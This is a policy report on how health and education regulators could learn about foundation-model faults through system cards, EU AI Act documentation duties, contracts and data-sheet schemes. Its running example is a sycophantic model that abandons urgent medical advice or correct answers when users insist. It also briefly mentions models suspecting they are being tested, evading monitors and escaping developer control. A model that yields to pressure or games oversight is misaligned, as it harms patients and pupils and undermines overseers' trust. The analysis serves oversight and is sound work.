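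None of these scores measures whether the model keeps advising a patient to call an ambulance after the patient objects. The card's table of contents has no heading for sycophancy in its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment, although a relevant test could appear under another name. The closest match is a set of long simulated conversations in which an adversarial "user" reacts to what the model writes. That is the right method for the case of the man with chest pain, but OpenAI used it for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and scored whether each reply complied with its own safety policies. OpenAI can evidently run the test that the device regulator needs, and the regulator could ask it to do so.

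The education regulator would find less. OpenAI reports improvement in all six categories it tested for how the model treats users under 18: sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These results matter to a school, but they do not cover whether the model teaches fractions correctly or abandons a correct explanation when a pupil insists it is wrong.

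The test results may not carry over to the tutoring service either. OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for under-18s switched on, and the model applies those protections when the user is known or predicted to be a minor. Some other protections, such as reminders to take a break, are part of ChatGPT. The tutoring firm rents the model through an API, and the regulator would have to ask whether the firm tells the model that the user is a child.

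The GPT-6 Astra card is unusually specific about how monitoring differs between the interfaces through which firms can rent the model. OpenAI runs a system that checks whether the model is acting outside its user's instructions, but not on the Chat Completions interface. On another interface, the Responses API, OpenAI monitors some requests but cannot link them into a whole conversation or pause the conversation automatically. The system is aimed at agents that use tools and would probably do nothing about bad medical advice, but these differences are a good reason to ask the device maker which interface it uses as well as which model.

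OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. Products with different names can also share a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a single model sold with different levels of safeguards.

The statement on training data is brief even by OpenAI's standards, mentioning "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, named three kinds of source: the public internet, partner companies, and users or paid trainers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Anthropic's June models, lists their architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed despite a lengthy system card.

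OpenAI discusses a past incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that arose from difficult cybersecurity problems. It also built a test from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and reports that GPT-6 Astra repeats those errors less often than its predecessor. OpenAI therefore has a collection of user complaints that it can sort and reuse. The card gives overall results from this collection, but a health regulator would want to know how many complaints concerned medical advice and what went wrong.

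New documents also appear quickly. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card on 22 September and updated both models on 7 October (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). It introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. If a regulator had started a three-month review of the Astra card on the day it came out, newer documents would have appeared before the review was finished.

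Developers sometimes document a change only after releasing it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, gave safety results for an update to ChatGPT's default model that had gone live more than three weeks earlier. It covered how the model responds to people in distress, information a health regulator might have wanted before the release.

### How much developers disclose

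*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) compares what 13 companies disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover the resources that went into each company's flagship model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could clarify their practices during the scoring.

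| Group | Companies and scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 15 |

The overall average was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in the first edition, in 2023. Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes in the index, which has new indicators and includes companies that had not taken part before. But Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had once disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

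Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. The last two matter most to sector regulators. From them, a health regulator could learn how many people ask a model about symptoms, and an education regulator how many of its users are children. Companies publish more about their safety tests, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a regulator cannot tell from these documents how much that overlap inflated a model's score.

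The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation. This is somewhat encouraging for regulators, since device makers and tutoring firms are business customers too. But the index measures only disclosure, so a company could score 95 by thoroughly describing a poor model, and a low score does not mean that a model is unsafe.

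Even a complete account of one model may leave out the origin of a fault. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the datasets, tests and other models that contributed to 15 families of foundation models. It records 2,778 links, some nine steps away from the finished model. In one case, taken from Anthropic's own technical report, an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements generated by Claude 3 because it had accidentally learned from them.

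The sycophancy fault could arise in a similar way. Developers sometimes use one model to rate another's answers during training. If the rating model gives agreeable answers higher scores, the new model may learn to yield to users. A regulator could not find that cause in a card that describes only the new model.

### What the law makes developers publish

Until recently, nearly all of this publication was voluntary. California and the EU now require some of it.

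California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with a way for the public to contact the developer. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

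Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law separately requires developers to report certain incidents to the state.

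The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as help with weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose 60 heart patients die in separate incidents over a year because advice from the symptom-advice device persuaded them not to call an ambulance. Their deaths would not fit the definition, so a developer could comply fully without disclosing the fault that caused them. The list of intended uses may help a little, if the developer mentions or excludes medical advice.

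California's other law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day. It requires developers of generative AI available to the Californian public to post a summary of the datasets used to train it. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law also applies to a company that substantially modifies someone else's model, for example by training it further. If the tutoring firm had done that with pupils' exercises, it would have to publish its own summary, but a firm that only writes instructions for the model probably would not have to. The law exempts systems available only to a hospital's medical staff, and it contains no penalty of its own.

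The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Models that reached the market from 2 August 2025 need a summary from the start, while developers of older models have until August 2027. Developers must describe the main datasets and list the web domains from which they took the most text, normally the top 10%. They must also state whether they trained on users' data or on material generated by other models. They can report the dataset's size very approximately, because one of the template's three ranges for text runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens (word fragments).

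Lawmakers intended the list of training domains particularly for copyright holders. A health regulator could use it to check whether a model was trained heavily on patient forums, and an education regulator could look for textbook publishers. Neither could infer from the list how the model behaves, because it doesn't cover the human ratings that may have encouraged sycophancy.

### When a health body demanded a model card

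The US federal office responsible for health information technology specified what a model card for its own sector should contain. The office certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, set conditions for certified software that includes tools to support clinical decisions. From 1 January 2025, software companies that supplied predictive tools had to let users see 31 "source attributes" for each tool.

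The attributes include the tool's intended patients and users, its known risks and limitations, and situations where people should not use it. Others cover how well the training data represented different groups, how accurate and fair the tool was in testing, and how often its maker would update it. Unlike most published system cards, this list is based on what a clinician needs to know. It covers about half of the eight questions but includes little about past incidents or logs.

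The office has no authority over foundation model developers. It imposed the duty on the record-software companies, which needed its certification because many hospitals must use certified software to avoid cuts in Medicare payments. A company that built a predictive tool on a rented language model would have had to obtain some of the information from the model's developer. Hospitals could also add tools from other suppliers. For those tools, the software only had to provide a place to record the attributes, and somebody else had to enter them.

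The rule would not have covered the symptom-advice device, which patients use directly. It also did not make the attributes public, since they were for users of the software, but it did require the companies to publish a summary of how they managed the risks of the tools they supplied.

At the end of December 2025, the same office proposed dropping the attributes as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. The attributes remain a condition of certification until a final rule removing them takes effect, so a regulator that wants to rely on them should first check whether that has happened.

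### Is publication enough?

Unlike confidential disclosure, publication gives the device regulator, the schools inspectorate and their counterparts abroad the same information at the same time, and none of them has to negotiate for it. It also lets outsiders look for errors and omissions. Developers do publish findings that a sector regulator could never obtain by testing, including unflattering ones. For example, OpenAI examined GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning during simulated coding tasks and found signs that the model suspected a test in about 9% of them, compared with under 3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

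Developers choose which tests to report, and they also change the tests. OpenAI warns that scores in one system card are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. To compensate, it includes older models in its new tables. This helps regulators compare models, but it helps less when they want to know whether a particular fault has persisted since last year and the developer has stopped reporting the relevant test.

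Public scrutiny partly compensates for selective disclosure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews OpenAI's November card and disputes how reassuring its results are. But he skips what he considers routine, and OpenAI's seven headline findings, which he discusses one by one, concern matters such as cyberattacks, AI research and evading monitors. None is about health or schooling, so a careful reader of system cards may still have no reason to look for the fault in the tutor.

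Developers also withhold details for security. OpenAI describes its safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in a public summary of an internal report, but says it left out details that could help attackers. It is reasonable to withhold a method of bypassing a safeguard against biological weapons, but security is a weak reason to conceal that a model drops urgent medical advice after three objections, because a patient who knew this would be safer. The tutoring service is a slightly harder case, since a pupil who learned that persistence works might use it to get full marks.

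A competitor could profit from a detailed account of how a developer assembled its training data, but would gain much less from a list of the model's known failures, though the developer may worry that such a list will hurt sales. xAI sued California at the end of 2025, arguing that the state's training data law, AB 2013, would force it to give away trade secrets. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. IBM's score of 95 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that a developer can disclose a lot and remain commercially viable. However, IBM sells to cautious businesses, and a company competing to build the most capable model may have more to lose.

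The lack of sector detail is the hardest problem to solve by publication alone. A developer cannot write a useful chapter for every regulator of every product that might contain its model, and trying to do so would make the card far longer than 28,000 words. A regulator could do part of the work itself. For example, the device regulator could write a set of conversations in which patients argue with urgent advice, and invite every major developer to publish its results. This would take few resources, and developers that already run simulated conversations about self-harm could easily add the new set. But the results would be useful only once the device maker had named the model version its device uses.

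## Information passed down the supply chain

A regulator can ask the device maker which model version the symptom-advice device uses. For most of the other seven questions, the device maker would first need the answer from the developer. Supply-chain disclosure is a legal duty on a supplier to give its customer information about what it supplies. The customer needs this information to meet its own legal duties, and the regulator gets it by inspecting the customer, which it already regulates.

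Supply-chain disclosure goes only to customers, so a developer can include test results that it would not publish. Unlike filing documents with an authority, it also gives the information to customers, who read it and can act on it. For example, a device maker that learns that its model gives way to insistent patients can add a fixed rule about chest pain before the fault hurts anyone.

The regulator needs no authority over the developer, but it sees only the information that reached the customer. It also needs authority over a customer that has that information. The FDA has authority over the device maker. Ofsted has authority over the school but not the tutoring firm that supplies it, so the firm would have to pass the developer's information on to the school before an inspector could ask for it.

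### Two lists in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most developed duty of this kind for foundation models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, as amended in July 2026, requires developers to prepare two sets of documents and keep them up to date.

Article 53(1)(a) requires the developer to write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. The developer hands over this documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to make a second set of information available to downstream firms that "intend to integrate" the model into an AI system, so a firm can ask for it before choosing a model. Annex XII sets the minimum contents of this second set.

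The table compares both lists with the eight questions, using artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* and the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Some items in Annex XI apply only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

| Question | Annex XI, for authorities | Annex XII, for downstream firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Release date | Release date; versions of related software |
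| Known failures | Evaluation results and methods for finding limitations (systemic risk only) | Not listed |
| Results for groups | Methods for detecting bias in the data, but no results by group | Not listed |
| Safeguards | Acceptable use policy; adversarial testing and alignment (systemic risk only) | Acceptable use policy |
| Changes and notice | No notice period | No notice period |
| Past incidents | Not listed | Not listed |
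| Training and test data | Type, origin, quantity, main characteristics and selection | Type, origin and curation |
| Logs | Not listed | Not listed |

One item in Annex XI could help explain the sycophancy fault. It requires the developer to describe what the model "is designed to optimise for", and an honest description might mention human ratings that favoured agreeable replies. Only authorities are entitled to that description. Annex XII is more useful for practical matters, such as how to connect the model to other software and how much text it accepts.

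Annex XII is only a minimum, however. Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream firms a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to comply with the Act. If a developer's own tests show that its model withdraws urgent advice after three objections, a device maker could hardly understand the model's limitations without knowing this. But the same provision protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer might argue that a list of failures is confidential.

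Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, is more optimistic. He compares the Act's documentation to a standard model card, with results for subgroups and known failure modes, and concludes that downstream firms will receive what they need. Annex XII lists neither. He also quotes Article 53 as requiring developers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but that phrase does not appear in the article.

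In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to every developer. The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two lists and marks which entries are for the AI Office, for national authorities and for downstream firms.

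Developers that sign the chapter also agree to answer downstream firms' follow-up questions, normally within 14 days, if a firm needs the answer to understand the model or comply with the Act. This is probably more useful to the device maker than the form. The device maker could ask how often the model changes correct medical advice when a patient objects, and whether the developer has tested this. But the code binds only developers that sign it. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

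Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide either set of documents if they publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A tutoring firm that builds on a small open model therefore cannot claim Annex XII information under Article 53. This may matter little, because the developer must publish several of the same facts to qualify for the exemption, and the firm can test its own copy of the model as often as it likes.

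### What a recruitment system would need

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines how a downstream firm could show compliance with the Act. University researchers worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical system that reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist. The system uses another company's foundation model without further training. The team turned the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions.

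A firm can answer some of these questions by testing its own product. For example, it can submit CVs from varied invented applicants and compare the scores. It depends on the developer to answer others, such as what risks come from model updates that the firm does not control, and whether the firm can see the whole computation behind a score, including any part that a third party's component performs.

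Punzi and colleagues conclude that Annex XII gives downstream firms too little technical information to assess compliance properly, and that the code of practice does not supply most of what is missing. These firms are still legally responsible for the finished system. Punzi and colleagues argue that giving them access to the more detailed information listed in Annex XI would help.

They are probably right that Annex XII is too thin, but they rely on a reading of the legal texts and leave trials in real recruitment systems to later research. They also call Annex XII a "strict subset" of Annex XI, although it has a few items of its own, including software versions and the maximum size of inputs. Annex XI would not solve the device maker's problem. It would cover how the developer trained the model and, for the most capable models, how the model performed in evaluations, but not necessarily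 how it treats older patients or what went wrong in other products.

It might be better to add known failure modes and the conditions that trigger them to Annex XII. Article 53 allows the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII in response to technological developments, without a new Act.

### Can a firm get the rest by contract?

The Act already uses almost these words elsewhere. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, some companies must tell others about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty applies when a company puts its name on someone else's high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. A firm that turned a general chatbot into an exam-marking tool could benefit from this duty, unless the chatbot's provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The tutoring firm rents a model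 and builds its own system, so it would normally have to rely on a different paragraph.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act, but the companies decide the details. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a foundation model.

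According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including educational ones, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even after those dates, recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) envisages limiting some of the Act's duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

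A good contract could answer nearly all eight questions. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, works through the duties on high-risk systems and suggests what a supplier might have to share for each. His suggestions include:

- events that could make performance worse, and differences in performance between settings
- the content and quality of training data, and the results of any bias tests
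- updates and newly discovered weaknesses
- serious incidents in other products that use the same model
- logs that the supplier holds, which a firm using an API typically cannot see.

He recommends that suppliers send some information without waiting for a request, because a customer cannot ask about an update it has not heard of. The customer would have to request other information, such as what it needs for an incident investigation, and the supplier could refuse requests that have no connection to a specific legal duty. The supplier probably could not refuse to tell the tutoring firm whether the model abandons correct answers when a child insists, since the firm would need to know this to manage risks and show that its product is accurate.

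The tutoring firm may not be able to obtain such a contract, since small customers usually have to accept standard terms. The firm can point out that it cannot lawfully sell its product without the agreement, but it has more to lose than the developer if the talks fail. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists fines for the makers, importers and professional users of high-risk systems but not for component suppliers, although national law could add penalties for suppliers.

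The developer can also decline the business. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be free to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, but that the exclusion should not protect a supplier that markets its model for such uses or knowingly accepts them. Under this proposal, a developer that advertised its model to hospitals could not rely on the exclusion. A developer that neither marketed its model for the excluded use nor knowingly accepted that use could still leave the device maker to choose between finding another model and breaching its contract.

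Many firms reach models through cloud platforms that resell them, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry, and may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing contracts, from developer to platform and from platform to device maker. Article 25(4) would then apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the device maker concerning the high-risk product. This approach is practical because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. But the developer would have no duty to the device maker under that paragraph, and the platform could pass on only what the developer had told it. Schnurr acknowledges that the Act barely addresses links earlier in the supply chain.

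CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Microsoft, which offers other companies' models through its platform. CERRE says these members are not responsible for the contents, but regulators should still look carefully at a recommendation that would limit the duties of developers selling through platforms.

Article 53 gives the device maker a stronger claim, because it covers any firm that intends to integrate the model, with or without a contract. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also launched a reporting channel where downstream firms can complain.

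Official templates would help small firms most. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for Article 25(4), but Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it had not yet done so. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says the Commission planned guidance for 2026 on subjects including responsibilities along the value chain.

A large medical software company can probably get much of the information it needs from a foundation model's developer by contract, but a ten-person tutoring firm probably can't unless its regulator demands the same information from every firm in the market. The developer would then have to provide the information or lose its customers across the whole sector.

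### How chemical suppliers warn their customers

EU chemicals law requires suppliers to pass information down the supply chain, rather than leaving this to negotiation. REACH, the main EU regulation on chemicals, has applied since 2007, and EU rules on safety data sheets predate it.

When a factory buys a hazardous solvent, the supplier must provide a free safety data sheet no later than the first delivery. The sheet has 16 standard sections, including ones on hazards, ingredients, first aid, storage, protective equipment and toxicity. If new information about hazards emerges, the supplier must update the sheet without delay and send it to everyone who received the solvent in the previous 12 months.

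The sheet may also include exposure scenarios, which describe how people can use the substance safely. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a hazardous substance a year generally has to prepare them. One scenario might allow workers to clean metal parts for four hours a day if they wear gloves and use an extractor fan. The factory must compare its own practice with the scenario.

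If the factory wants to spray the solvent and no scenario covers spraying, it has a right to tell the supplier about this use in writing and ask for support. If the supplier decides that it cannot support the use because of the risk to health or the environment, it must give its reasons in writing to the factory and the European Chemicals Agency. The factory can then change its process or supplier or, in many cases, carry out its own safety assessment and report the use to the agency. An AI developer that excludes medical uses in its terms does not have to give anyone a reason.

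REACH also requires companies to pass information back up the chain. A customer that learns something new about a substance's hazards must tell its supplier, however the substance is used. It must also report evidence that the recommended precautions for a supported use may be inadequate. Distributors must pass this information on.

Under a similar rule for AI, information could pass between the makers of the two invented products. If the device maker found that the model gives in to insistent patients, it would report this to its cloud platform, which would have to tell the developer. The developer would update its information and send it to all recent customers, including the tutoring firm. The firm might then realise that its pupils had found the same fault.

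But compulsory data sheets can still be defective. In 2023, inspectors in 28 European countries checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets and found that 35% did not comply with the rules, according to the European Chemicals Agency. An earlier project, in 2011 and 2012, found defects in about half of the sheets. The drop is encouraging, though the two projects may not have checked the same things.

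Faulty data sheets also accumulate when a customer combines several products. If 35% of sheets are defective and the defects are independent, a paint maker that buys four ingredients has only an 18% chance of receiving four compliant sheets. Not every defect is dangerous, and inspectors may have concentrated on companies they already suspected. Even so, a regulator that introduced data sheets for AI models would need to budget for checking them. It could use its existing product tests to check whether a model fails in ways that its sheet does not mention.

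### Bought-in software in medical devices

Medical device makers already have to manage components they did not make. The FDA's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require a maker to choose suppliers based on whether they can meet its requirements and on the risk to the device. Where applicable, the maker must also get the supplier's written agreement to notify it before making changes that could stop the component from meeting those requirements.

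For the symptom-advice device, such an agreement would need to define which changes count. A developer might regard a friendlier tone as a minor improvement, while the device maker would want to know whether the change made the model more likely to agree with patients.

A second standard, IEC 62304, covers "software of unknown provenance", which includes generally available software not developed for use in a medical device. A foundation model seems to fit that description, although such software did not typically run on someone else's server when the standard was written. The device maker must record the software's name, manufacturer and version, and specify what it needs the software to do. If a failure could contribute to harm, the maker must also check any list of known faults that the supplier publishes for that version.

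This is close to the second of the eight questions, but the standard binds only the device maker. If the developer publishes no list of faults, the device maker has nothing to check. Bugs in conventional software are also more clear-cut. A supplier can report that a program crashes on 29 February and later report that it has fixed the problem. If a model gives in to patients who insist, the supplier has to report a failure rate and describe the test, and an update may only make the failure less common.

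US law also requires a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in a product, for many new medical devices that can connect to the internet. Congress introduced the requirement in December 2022, mainly for cybersecurity. If researchers find a flaw in a component, a device maker or the FDA can use the lists to identify the devices that contain it.

The same method would help find every device that runs on a particular model version. But the law refers to commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components, and it is unclear whether these include a model that runs on its developer's servers. The FDA could remove the doubt by asking device makers to list rented models and their versions. The list would let the FDA compare complaints about different devices that share a model, though it would not describe the model's faults. No equivalent US requirement applies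 to the tutoring service.

### A safety data sheet for the model

The device maker could ask its developer for a document modelled on a chemical safety data sheet. The entries below are invented.

| Section | Chemical equivalent | Entry for the symptom-advice device's model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name of substance and supplier | Model name and dated version; cloud platform and interface; retirement date |
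| Known hazards | Hazard classification | Abandons correct advice after two or three confident objections, even without new facts; 120 of 2,000 test conversations |
| Ingredients | Composition | Main kinds of training data; whether people or other models rated the answers |
| Supported use | Exposure scenario | Adults describing new symptoms in English, for up to ten messages |
| Precautions | Gloves, ventilation | A fixed emergency rule that the model cannot override; no instruction to reassure the patient |
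| Test results | Toxicity data | Results by age and language; "not tested with under-18s" |
| Incidents | New hazard information | Similar failures in other customers' products, without their names |
| Records | None | Which inputs and outputs the developer keeps, and for how long |
| Revisions | Revision date | Changes since the last version, and which tests the developer repeated |

The developer would complete most of the sheet, while the device maker would describe its intended use and ask the developer to support that use. The description of the hazard should be fairly general. If the sheet mentioned only urgent medical advice, the tutoring firm might not recognise the same fault when its tutor agrees that a quarter is larger than a third.

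A regulator could ask to see the sheet during an ordinary inspection of the device maker. The sheet would cover most of the eight questions in a few pages, and any blanks would also be informative. But the comparison with chemicals fails in several ways.

A factory can usually describe how it uses a solvent in a few lines. The use of the symptom-advice device is harder to describe, because its maker can limit who uses it and for how long, but not what patients type. A patient may first describe a cough and mention chest pain several messages later. The supported use would therefore have to cover a range of conversations, and the developer could test only a sample of them. If the device also searches the web, its answers depend on another supplier, which Schnurr notes may not know that a high-risk system is using its service.

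Frequent new versions would also make a sheet hard to keep accurate. The solvent's chemical properties stay the same, so its supplier can build up evidence over decades. OpenAI, by contrast, released or updated models in the GPT-6 family several times between September and November 2026. A developer could reuse much of a sheet from one version to the next, but it would have to repeat the tests for the most serious hazards to avoid presenting an old model's results as the new one's.

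The most basic difference is that there is no simple way to work out a model's hazards from its ingredients. Chemists have standard tests for properties such as skin irritation, and EU law has formulas for estimating some of a mixture's hazards from the concentrations of its ingredients. Nobody can calculate from a model's training data how often it will give in to a patient. The model's behaviour also depends on each downstream firm's instructions.

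A sheet for an AI model would therefore have to describe how the model behaved under stated conditions, and the device maker would still have to test its own product.

### Recording a model's ancestry

Even a cooperative developer would find the "ingredients" section difficult to complete, because a model's ingredients include other models. Hong and colleagues, mentioned earlier for their work on the ancestry of foundation models, propose recording this in a model map, a diagram in which each point is a dataset, website, test, model or AI service, and each arrow shows that one of them influenced another.

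How one model influenced another matters as much as which models were involved. Hong and colleagues define 13 kinds of influence. A developer might use an older model to write training examples, filter out poor data, or rate the new model's answers during training. The older model could also check the new model's answers while people are using it, in which case a change to the older model could immediately affect what users see. A dataset already made with the older model would stay the same.

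The label most relevant to the sycophancy fault is "preference learning", which covers the use of one model's answers or ratings to shape another's behaviour. If a regulator discovers that a rating model gives higher marks to agreeable answers, a set of model maps would show which other models learned from its ratings, and the regulator could test those first. The arrows would not prove that they had inherited the fault. The developer may have corrected it later, or any sycophancy in those models may have come from somewhere else.

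There is some evidence that choices made early in the chain affect later products in ways that a list of ingredients would not show. Hopkins and colleagues found that making an upstream model satisfy certain fairness measures changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in models adapted from it, even when the adapted models used a different measure. A downstream firm could not learn this from the names of the two models alone, and would also need to know what the upstream developer had tried to achieve.

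Hong and colleagues drew their maps by hand from technical publications, so the maps show only what developers disclosed. The largest example in their introduction is OLMo 3, a family of open models. Its map has 681 items and 1,357 connections, about half as many connections as they recorded for all 15 model families combined. The map is probably this large because OLMo 3's developer published more than most, although the family may have an unusually complicated ancestry. A regulator that treated a small map as a sign of a simpler or safer model would reward developers for disclosing less.

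Only developers can fill in the missing parts, and they may not want every customer to know which models they trained on, particularly if a competitor made them. The Model Documentation Form already has an entry for earlier general-purpose models that a developer modified to produce the new one. Extending that entry to models that generated training data or rated answers would cover the links most relevant to the sycophancy fault. A downstream firm could benefit without the full map of several hundred items. If it knew its model was trained on another model's ratings, it could at least ask whether the developer had checked those ratings for a preference for agreeable answers.

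## Conditions set by public buyers, and the case of schools

A small tutoring firm is unlikely to get failure data from a large model developer just by asking. Its request is more likely to succeed if schools refuse to buy the service without the data. A purchasing condition is a requirement that a buyer attaches to a sale, in this case that the seller disclose certain facts. The buyer needs no statutory power to set one, because the seller can refuse and lose the order.

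A purchasing condition binds only firms that want to sell to a particular buyer, while regulation applies to every seller in a market and carries penalties. Purchasing conditions also differ from the private contracts that a device maker negotiates with its developer, because a public buyer can ask every bidder the same questions and reserve the right to pass the answers to a regulator. Without that right, the answers stay with the buyer, which is usually a school or hospital rather than the body that supervises it.

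Education depends on conditions set by public buyers more than health does, because few education authorities outside the EU have any power over the products themselves. In the EU, the AI Act covers some classroom systems.

### Who has power over the software firm

| Body | Role | Power over a software supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Education (DfE), England | Funds schools, issues guidance, commissions some software | Sets terms for what it commissions; no general power to demand a supplier's documents |
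| Ofsted | Inspects schools | None; it can question the school |
| English schools and academy trusts | Choose and buy most of their software | Whatever the contract gives them |
| US Department of Education | Distributes federal money; enforces pupil privacy law against schools | Very little; federal law bars it from directing schools' choice of teaching materials |
| US states | Make most school law | Can legislate; California, for example, bans school apps from selling pupils' data |
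| US school districts | Buy software for their schools | Whatever the contract gives them |
| Education Services Australia | Runs a shared vetting scheme | Can rate a product, or record that its supplier did not take part |
| Victorian Department of Education, Australia | Runs the state's government schools | Can forbid those schools to use a product |

The United States has about 13,000 school districts, and each could ask suppliers different questions. State privacy laws apply directly to suppliers, but they cover how pupils' data is handled, not whether an AI tutor teaches something false. The Southern Regional Education Board, an advisory body for southern states, recommends in *Update Safety Policies* (2025) that states regularly review their education technology policies to protect minors from AI-related harm, but each state decides whether to do so.

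Schools in England have had a statutory duty since 2016 to provide appropriate filtering and monitoring, as Powell notes in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*. The school is legally responsible for the filter, but the supplier and the developer know how it works.

### England's standards for classroom AI

The Department for Education published "product safety expectations" for generative AI in January 2025. It revised them in January 2026 and renamed them "standards"; govdiff (2026), a site that tracks edits to government pages, recorded the change. The department's *Generative AI* (2026) now has 13 headings, including four new ones on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

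For filtering, the DfE expects a product to block harmful content reliably throughout a conversation, in several languages and despite misspellings. The supplier should adjust the filter for a pupil's age and any special educational needs. For monitoring, the product should record what pupils type and its responses, and alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful material or discloses something that suggests a risk to their safety. It should also report how long each pupil uses it and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them.

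Under the testing requirements, a supplier should test with "a diverse and realistic range" of users and uses, and test new versions or models before release. It should also assess the risks of every product and have a formal complaints procedure.

The new sections are more specific. By default, an AI tutor should start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step, and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should not use phrases such as "I think", or a name or avatar that suggests a person. The DfE also expects time limits that pupils cannot bypass, although a teacher can override them and record why. If a pupil shows signs of distress, the product should direct them to human help and, where appropriate, notify the school's safeguarding lead. Suppliers should publish their mental health crisis protocol, a plan for assessing the product's effect on child development, and records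 of expert oversight.

A tutoring firm could build many of these features, such as time limits, staff alerts and usage reports, with ordinary software around almost any model. The model's behaviour is harder to control, and the DfE acknowledges that some standards "need to be met further up the supply chain". Its guidance makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring that those standards are met, but gives that supplier no right to information from the developer.

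### Sycophancy in the standards

In its section on manipulation, the DfE expects products not to use "sycophancy and flattery", which is the fault in the two invented products. It gives the example "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" A tutor that congratulates a pupil for insisting that a quarter is larger than a third would not meet this expectation.

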